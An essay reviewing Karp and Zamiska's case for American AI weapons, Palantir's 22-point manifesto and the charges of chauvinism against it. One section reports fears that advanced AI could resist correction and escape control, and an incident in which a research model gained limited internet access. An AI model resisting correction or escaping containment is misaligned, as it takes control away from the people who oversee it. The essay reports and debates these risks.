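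It also matters whether each side could check that the other had stopped. The history of biological weapons supports Karp. The United States gave them up in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme. America seems to have lost little by refraining, since it had other ways to deter an attack, but it might not be so lucky again. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't see whether a drone's software lets it choose its own targets. The data centres that train the largest AI models are much easier to find. An agreement to limit those models might therefore be easier to police than a ban on autonomous drones, although Karp's essay treats the two as parts of one race.

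The essay offers no evidence about what China would do if America stopped. Meyer (2023), in *Palantir’s Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex*, allowed that China's military AI might justify a close partnership between the Pentagon and industry, but said that "the knockout evidence isn't public". China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon, so there is little reason to doubt that its army wants AI weapons. It is harder to know whether China would keep building them under an agreement it could verify.

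### The dangers of a race

Critics also think the race itself could start wars or make them worse. Hartung, who studies the arms industry, notes that very complex software may fail in battle, and cites the military analyst Michael Klare's warning that failures could set off conflicts nobody wanted. Speed adds to the danger. If the side that shoots first is likely to win, each side has to worry that the other will do so, and has less time to check whether an alarm is real. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm, but a faster system might not have left him time to think.

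Hartung expects competition to push people like Petrov out of the decision. He quotes Frank Kendall, President Biden's Air Force secretary, as saying, "If you have a human in the loop, you will lose." The Pentagon's formal rule requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

A government that can fight without risking many of its own soldiers may go to war more readily, and civilians on the other side would suffer much of the harm. This seems to me the hardest of Hartung's objections for a democracy to answer, because fear of casualties is one of the main reasons voters are reluctant to fight. But cheap drones also help countries resist invasion, as Ukraine has shown, so they make some wars riskier to start and others less risky.

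Hartung is less convincing when he predicts that AI weapons will do no better than earlier "miracle" weapons, such as the sensors that America scattered over Vietnam or Ronald Reagan's missile shield. Those cases are a good reason to distrust sales pitches, but they don't show that drones fail. At the Pentagon's budget briefing, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney cited the drone-on-drone fighting in Ukraine as something American forces needed to learn from.

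Karp ends his essay with the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein urged Roosevelt to look into an atomic bomb. He leaves out Einstein's later doubts about sending it. In 1947 Einstein told *Newsweek* that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. In 1954 he told the chemist Linus Pauling that signing the letter had been a great mistake, but that the danger of a German bomb gave some justification for it.

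Einstein's regret fits the stag hunt, because he thought building the bomb was right if Germany was building one and wrong if it wasn't. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project once he learned this, but the project continued. This suggests that a programme justified by a rival's progress will not necessarily stop when the rival turns out to be far behind. It doesn't prove that the Allies should have refrained in 1939, when they couldn't have known how far Germany would get.

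Karp and Zamiska reply that such objections avoid the real choice. They write that someone will build autonomous weapons, and that the question is whether America will do what it takes to keep the peace. They think pacifism appeals to people because it excuses them from difficult trade-offs. Their argument is a fair reply to someone who wants America to disarm alone, but it doesn't answer someone who wants to build the weapons more slowly, keep people in charge of them and negotiate limits.

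### What if nobody can control it?

Deterrence depends on a weapon's owner being able to control it. Some researchers fear that AI systems much more capable than people will pursue goals their makers didn't intend and resist correction. If that happened, it would make little difference whether the makers were American or Chinese.

Suppose, in the payoff tables, that every national programme adds to a danger that everyone shares, and so takes *c* points off both countries' scores. If China builds, the United States gets 1 − 2*c* by building and −*c* by refraining. If China refrains, the United States gets at most 4 − *c* by building and 3 by refraining. In both cases building is worse once *c* is greater than 1, so above that point a country should refrain even if its rival builds.

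This calculation should count only the danger that the American programme adds, which may be much less than the total danger from AI. If a Chinese system would escape control anyway, an American one might add little danger, and Karp's argument still holds. If racing makes both sides skimp on testing, the American programme might add a great deal. The danger also depends on what people build. A drone with a poor targeting program can kill the wrong people but can't take over a country. Most of the worry is about general models that can plan and write code, though military systems are starting to include them. Maven had Anthropic's Claude built into it by March 2026.

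*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes between the two kinds of project. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. They argue that China would almost certainly notice such a project and would fear either permanent American dominance or a system that nobody could control. China might then hack or even bomb the data centres to stop it. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", and want countries to rely on it instead of racing for a monopoly.

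Schmidt praised Karp and Zamiska's book, and Meyer reports that in 2023 he too opposed a pause, because it would help China. He, Hendrycks and Wang also want the United States to secure its own supply of drones. So one can accept much of the case for AI weapons and still reject a race to superintelligence. Karp and Zamiska's project is about targeting systems, drones and robots, so it isn't quite the one that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang criticise. But the three expect rivals to resist aims like "exclusive control", and a rival might struggle to tell from outside which project a large data centre was serving. Their own plan has a similar weakness, because a country that misread its rival's progress might attack for no reason.

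Karp has mostly responded to fears about control by talking about China. In an interview with Axios in November 2025, he said that America would have to "absorb a lot of risk", because either it or China would be the dominant player, and Americans would have far fewer rights if China was. Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Says a Surveillance State Is Preferable to China Winning* adds that when the conversation turned to existential risk, the main danger he named was "social instability". His point about rights is a serious response to worries about who will use AI to watch people, but it doesn't address the worry that AI will escape its users' control, since an American lead would then protect nobody's rights.

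According to IANS's *Being left behind in AI poses biggest risk to countries* (2026), Karp said in September 2026 that he didn't believe "the doom message", though it had "elements of truth", and that being left behind was "probably the biggest danger now". Two weeks later he told CNBC that the leading AI companies were really looking for protection from lawsuits, and that they could get it only through nationalisation. Novak (2026), in *Palantir CEO Says AI Apocalypse Hype Is Mostly About Dodging Liability*, also reports his more useful demand that companies disclosing a grave risk say what they are doing about it. This is sensible, but a company might respond to such a risk by pausing development for a while.

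### Will anyone slow down?

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It has since resumed frontier training without live internet access. The pause shows that a leading developer can stop when it finds a fault in its containment. But it lasted only eleven days, and stopping to fix a fault doesn't commit a company to giving up its lead.

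There have been signs of concern in China as well. On 3 November the country's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The same month an essay from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI which rapidly improved itself could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. At least some people in Beijing appear to take the danger seriously. But warning about the danger is different from offering to stop, and civilian safety standards give little information about what the army is doing with drones.

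Executives in the United States doubt that the American and Chinese governments will agree to slow AI development. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, called a slowdown "unrealistic" (Constantin, *‘Not everybody is going to pace themselves’*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks America should pause only if China does. He calls the chances of that "very low" but says "we should try" (International Business Times, *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development*, 2026). Narrower agreements are possible. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That was an easy promise, since neither seems to have wanted to hand the decision to a machine, but limits that require little sacrifice are a natural place to begin.

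Karp may be closer to Amodei than he sounds. He has said that he would strongly favour a complete pause on AI if America had no adversaries, according to gentic.news' *Palantir CEO's Stark Warning* (2026), which took the remark from a post on X. Sina Finance's *Palantir CEO称暂停AI如同让对手获胜* (2026) repeated the remark in September, along with his view that people who call for a pause are in effect asking for the adversary to win.

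Karp says he would stop building AI weapons if the United States had no adversaries. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would build even if no rival did, so Karp is reasoning like a player in a stag hunt, who prefers to cooperate if the other side will. He could reply that having no adversaries is very different from having one that has promised not to build, since the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. But then his disagreement with Amodei is mainly about whether anyone could verify a Chinese promise, and inspectors and engineers could investigate that while the United States went on building drones.

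## National identity, elites and the charge of chauvinism

If the United States is to have AI weapons, it needs engineers who are willing to build them. Karp and Zamiska think many are unwilling because educated Americans stopped believing in their country. In the 1960s and 1970s, they argue, critics attacked the idea of an American or Western identity. Karp and Zamiska write that the dismantling of "an entire system of privilege was rightly begun", but that nobody put a shared identity or set of values in its place. In their view, this left the country with an educated elite that had no clear idea of what it supported, though it knew what it opposed.

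Karp and Zamiska put much of the blame on universities, and especially on Edward Said's *Orientalism* (1978), which argued that Western scholarship about the East had helped to justify empire. Titus Techera, in Religion & Liberty's *Our Technofounder Future*, finds their account of the consumer internet the most distinctive part of the argument. In their account, founders such as Steve Jobs distrusted the state, so they could be useful only by satisfying private wants, and the market took the place that belief had held. Leaders of all kinds kept quiet about their convictions for fear that "they will be punished in the contemporary public sphere", and many ended up unsure whether they had any.

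Some of this is plausible. The book charts the share of Harvard graduates who go into finance or consulting, which Rosado puts at almost half. But high pay would explain that share about as well as lost belief. China fits the theory less well. Its government promotes patriotism relentlessly, and its universities never had America's quarrel over Western civilisation, yet Chinese engineers built some of the world's largest shopping, gaming and food delivery companies. Talented people seem to go into consumer apps wherever the market is large enough.

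The claim about punishment looks odd in light of later events. Karp has spoken his mind for years while Palantir's value soared. In 2026 the technology executive who suffered most visibly for stating his convictions was probably Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and it was the government that punished his company.

Still, several reviewers welcomed the call for shared purpose. Quillette's *Deprograming Patriotism* (2025) agreed that the culture had "lost sight of its metaphysical horizons". Rosado liked the demand for civic rituals and for stories that help citizens forgive one another. The philosopher Alex Priou called the book's spirit "manifestly noble" and praised its unironic use of lofty language. Dessauer also wanted the American left to become more patriotic. He borrowed the term "enlightened patriotism" from the political theorist Steven Smith, who uses it to mean loyalty that is honest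 about the country's faults.

### Huntington, Clark and Walser

Karp and Zamiska call their commitment to liberalism, including individual rights and fairness, "firm and uncontroversial". Priou points out that they also reject "blood-and-soil conceptions of peoplehood" and want American membership to mean more than ethnic or religious identity. But they draw on three figures who make many liberals uneasy.

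The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in the 1990s that future conflicts would mostly be between civilisations. The book reproduces a map from his work, the Huntington-Wallace line, which marks the eastern edge of the West. In a letter to shareholders in February 2025, Karp also quoted Huntington's view that the West owed its rise to its "superiority in applying organized violence" and not to better ideas or values. That view is rather unflattering to the West, so it doesn't make Karp a chauvinist. The map is a bigger problem, because it cuts through Ukraine and leaves the mainly Orthodox east of the country outside the West. Huntington also thought that shared culture made a war between Russia and Ukraine unlikely, but Palantir has been helping Ukraine fight one since 2022.

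In the first episode of *Civilisation*, a 1969 BBC series about the art and ideas of Western Europe, the art historian Kenneth Clark compared a statue of Apollo with an African mask and said that the Apollo embodied a higher state of civilisation. Karp and Zamiska are interested in Clark's willingness to judge, which they think educated people have lost. They have a point about art, since a critic who can't call one work better than another isn't very useful. But Clark used two objects to judge the societies that made them, and that requires much more evidence.

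The third figure, the German novelist Martin Walser, accepted a major peace prize in St Paul's Church in Frankfurt in October 1998. He used his speech to attack the public culture of Holocaust remembrance, which he said had become a "moral cudgel", and argued that conscience was a private matter. The audience gave him a standing ovation. Ignatz Bubis, who led the Central Council of Jews in Germany and was in the church, called the speech "intellectual arson" the next day.

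Karp was then a doctoral student in Frankfurt. He made the speech the case study of his dissertation, *Aggression in the Life-World* (2002), long before he and Zamiska discussed it in their book. The literary scholar Jens Martin Gurr explains that Karp applied the philosopher Theodor Adorno's notion of "jargon" to the speech. Adorno had accused existentialists of using words such as "authenticity" to make social domination look like a permanent part of human life. Karp argued that such language lets speakers voice a wish that the group's rules forbid while showing that they know those rules. He thought this draws speaker and listeners together, often by excluding someone else.

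Walser's speech fits the theory well. He began by describing himself in the third person and moved on to "we Germans". He attacked "preachers" of guilt without naming them, so his listeners could feel that they were the victims. Karp thought these techniques mattered more than Walser's arguments.

Karp's supervisor, the social psychologist Karola Brede, studied the same speech and concluded that Walser had sided with antisemites, because his "we Germans" left out German Jews such as Bubis. Karp didn't make that judgement, and thought Walser probably didn't realise the effect of his speech. The dissertation shows that Karp understood, in unusual detail, how a speaker can create a "we" by excluding people, though it would be unfair to read it as a plan for his later career. He now wants a stronger national "we", but apart from rejecting blood and soil, he and Zamiska seem to offer little to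 stop it from excluding people in the same way.

### The 22-point summary

Palantir posted its summary of the book on X on 18 April 2026, which began "Because we get asked a lot". The post was about 1,000 words long, according to The Independent's *Surveillance tech giant Palantir posts manifesto on X dealing with national service* (2026), and its 32 million views probably far outnumber the book's readers.

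Several of the 22 points restate the case for software-based hard power and AI weapons. Others call for universal national service, the rearming of Germany and Japan, a role for Silicon Valley in fighting violent crime, and better pay for public servants. The last three points caused the most alarm. Karpf (2026) quotes them at length in *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat*. They attack the elite's intolerance of religion, describe some cultures as "dysfunctional and regressive", and urge Americans to resist "a vacant and hollow pluralism".

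Comparing the post with the book shows how much the shortening changed:

| Subject | In the book | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Hard power | Free societies need "something more than moral appeal" | The same words |
| The debt | An obligation "to support the state that made its rise possible" | A "moral debt to the country that made its rise possible" |
| Engineers' duty | To help defend the nation and to help articulate "a national project" | Only the defence of the nation |
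| The attack on privilege | "Rightly begun" | Left out |
| Blood-and-soil nationhood | Rejected | Left out |
| Inclusivity | A question about which virtues should replace those "jettisoned in the name of inclusivity" | A warning against "hollow" pluralism, and the question "inclusion into what?" |

The post condensing the book seems to quote more than it rewrites, so its harsher tone comes largely from what was cut. Even the phrase "regressive and harmful", which upset many people, appears to come from the book. But the post omits that Karp and Zamiska thought the attack on privilege was justified.

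Some of the points are mild. Drezner, in *Another Bizarre Corporate Manifesto Released Into the Wild*, found several "perfectly anodyne" when read without context, including one that says public servants "need not be our priests". Another says people should pause rather than celebrate when they defeat an enemy. A third praises America for advancing progressive values more than any other country, which is unusual in a nationalist manifesto.

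The point on national service is that it "should be a universal duty", but the proposal that follows is only for the country to "seriously consider" giving up its all-volunteer force (Fortune, 2026). The aim is for everyone to share the risk of the next war. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*, traces the idea to Charles Rangel, a Democratic congressman who wanted to bring back the draft. Karp and Zamiska complain that since conscription ended in 1973, political elites have "essentially enlisted others to fight their wars abroad". Their book includes a chart showing that the share of members of Congress who have served in the armed forces has fallen from above 70% in the early 1970s to below 20% now.

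There is some evidence that a draft would make Americans more reluctant to go to war. In a survey experiment published in 2011, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found that Americans were less willing to support a war if it came with a draft. But the proposal conflicts with the rest of the book, since drone swarms would weaken the restraint that a draft is meant to restore.

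The historical argument about Germany and Japan is weak. The summary says that "the postwar neutering of Germany and Japan must be undone", and that Germany's weakness is harming Europe. But West Germany had nearly half a million soldiers in the 1980s. The deep cuts came after 1990, when the Soviet threat had gone and most of Europe was spending less on defence. International Intrigue's *The shock behind Palantir's manifesto* adds that both countries are already rearming. Germany is recruiting 80,000 troops and buying 3,000 armoured vehicles, and Japan has lifted its ban on exporting lethal weapons.

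### Chauvinism or fascism?

Karpf, who studies digital politics, wrote of the summary's "gaudy techno-fascism" and thought nothing in it would look out of place in a modern version of Mussolini's regime. The Dutch political scientist Cas Mudde called the summary "Technofascism pure!", according to DW's *Palantir* (2026). Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, wrote that it is what evil would tweet if it could.

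Palantir seems not to have answered these charges, but Karp had talked about fascism before. His mother is African American and his father is Jewish, and Liberties reports his remark that under fascism he would be among the first people "on the wall". The book itself is a better defence, and "fascist" is the wrong word for it. Fascists want a single party, the suppression of opponents and the surrender of the individual to the nation. Karp and Zamiska ask for none of this, and they praise the West for protecting individuals from the state.

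Karpf worries more about what Palantir will do for the Trump administration, since a company can help an authoritarian government without believing in one. In 2025 the US immigration enforcement agency gave the company a $30 million contract, without competing bids, for a system that identifies noncitizens and tracks deportations. Thirteen former employees criticised Palantir's work for the administration in an open letter that year. Palantir's contracts, and the limits it sets on how customers use its software, are better evidence of what it will do for the administration than anything in the 22 points.

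The charge of chauvinism is harder to dismiss. Barthold reports that Karp said on television, on the day the book came out, that the West was obviously superior. People of every political persuasion think some customs are worse than others, and anyone who condemns slavery or child marriage is making the kind of judgement that the summary describes as now forbidden. That partly answers the charge, but the summary condemns whole cultures rather than practices, and it doesn't name any, so readers can supply whichever group they already dislike. Walser's unnamed "preachers" worked in much the same way, and Karp in particular should have noticed the similarity.

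### What are Americans supposed to believe in?

Karp and Zamiska want Americans to share something beyond liberalism, but Dessauer, who likes the book, thinks that it "does not fully articulate such a shared vision". He also finds no account of dissent in it, and asks when refusing to cooperate with the government is itself patriotic. Henry David Thoreau refused to pay tax partly because he opposed the Mexican-American War, and engineers who protest against military contracts may also think that they are serving their country.

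Universal service brings people together only if they agree on who must serve, as his own example shows. He admires the cohesion that military service brings to Israel, where he says everyone must serve. But most ultra-Orthodox and Arab citizens do not serve, and the ultra-Orthodox exemption is one of the country's most bitter disputes.

Priou notes that, for a book about a republic, *The Technological Republic* has "sparingly little to say" about how the people should govern themselves, and much more about how to organise a start-up. The essay in *Liberties* goes further, describing Karp cheering American operations in Venezuela and Iran as "one society just totally dominating" and mocking friends who would prefer a system of law in which everyone is equal. It questions what Palantir is defending if the West can survive only by giving up its principles.

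Karp and Zamiska could reply that a country has to survive before it can have principles, and that one of their 22 points explicitly leaves room for debate about whether to fight. That is fair, but the debate they have in mind is mostly about wars abroad. According to Liberties, their chapter on policing treats critics of facial recognition as too comfortable to care about crime. Some critics may be, but others worry about wrongful arrests, and given their commitment to individual rights, Karp and Zamiska should take that worry seriously.

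Conservatives have a different complaint. *Technological Nationalism*, a review in the religious magazine First Things, agrees that the nation needs renewal but argues that people also make sacrifices for God and family. Karp mentions God "sparingly" and says nothing about marriage. Techera also calls religion the book's major omission. Priou thinks Karp and Zamiska are of two minds about the nation, since they call it an "imagined community" and then say that belonging to it takes faith.

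Karp and Zamiska's reticence about religion is easier to defend than their reticence about everything else. A national identity based on Christianity would leave out tens of millions of Americans, including many of the engineers they want to recruit. They still need something to put in its place, and most liberals already share the values they name, such as rights, fairness and a willingness to forgive.

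### Greer's unmoored engineers

Tanner Greer's criticism is probably the most useful, because he wants what Karp and Zamiska want. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, judged his criticism more insightful in many ways than the attacks from the left. Greer agrees with them that a brilliant engineering elite has no attachment to the nation, which he calls "the problem of the unmoored engineer". But he objects that Karp and Zamiska never ask what attached earlier elites to the nation.

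Greer answers that question in *The Making of a Techno-Nationalist Elite*, an American Affairs essay about the Eastern Establishment, the industrialists and politicians who he thinks governed America from about 1870 to 1930. The Civil War brought them together, and they set out to join a divided country into one industrial market. Greer concludes from their history that a governing class needs three things: a political coalition, a source of wealth that gives its members common interests, and its own institutions and customs. Silicon Valley clearly has the wealth, but Greer doubts that it has the other two, and on his scholarstage blog he describes relations between technologists and other Republicans as tense. He also notes that Karp and Zamiska never explain how a "culturally progressive, immigrant-heavy industry" would come to identify with the nation.

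One reader of the blog objected that no such class ever governed. Between 1870 and 1930, the Eastern elite had to bargain with states and cities that ran their own affairs, strong party machines, and governments that kept prosecuting the big companies. This seems a fair correction to Greer's history, but it makes Silicon Valley's task look harder, because it suggests that even a rich and close-knit elite got only part of what it wanted.

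Greer is a little unfair to say that the book has no answer. National service would put future engineers alongside people they would otherwise never meet, and shared rituals might build loyalty over time. Greer also passes quickly over a drawback of his own model. Marriage within a narrow, mostly Protestant circle held the Eastern Establishment together, and Karp and Zamiska don't want a nation that rests on ethnicity or religion. But he is right that they leave out most of the politics. While reading, he wanted to shout at Karp, "Tell me something you actually believe!" Karp and Zamiska have no good excuse for the omission, since they complain at length about leaders who are afraid to commit themselves.

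### A patriotic supplier abroad

Palantir also sells to governments that have no reason to share its loyalty to the United States. Görgen (2026), in *Palantir’s ‘Manifesto’ and the Digital Sovereignty of Other Nations*, asks readers to imagine a Brazilian company with funding from Brazil's intelligence agency and contracts in American public health and education. He thinks the US government would summon Brazil's ambassador if the company announced that its engineers had a duty to defend Brazil and called other cultures regressive.

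Brazil is in roughly that position. Since March 2024, its education fund has used Palantir's software to manage data on school transport. The fund got the software through a state-owned IT company that had bought cloud services from Amazon, so Palantir never had to win its own tender. Carneiro (2026), in *The Algorithmic Deterrent*, raises the same question of sovereignty for other states that lack their own AI. Police in several German states also use versions of Palantir's software, and Mudde wants Europe to stop using it altogether.

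The manifesto didn't create this dependence. Palantir had to obey American law before it posted anything, and Amazon and Microsoft, which say much less about patriotism, have to obey it too. Palantir has long maintained that its customers control their own data, which helps with the fear of spying but not with the fear that Washington might order the company to stop serving a government it had quarrelled with. A Brazilian minister who took *The Technological Republic* seriously would conclude that Brazil's engineers owe their help to Brazil, and would ask them to build a replacement for Palantir.
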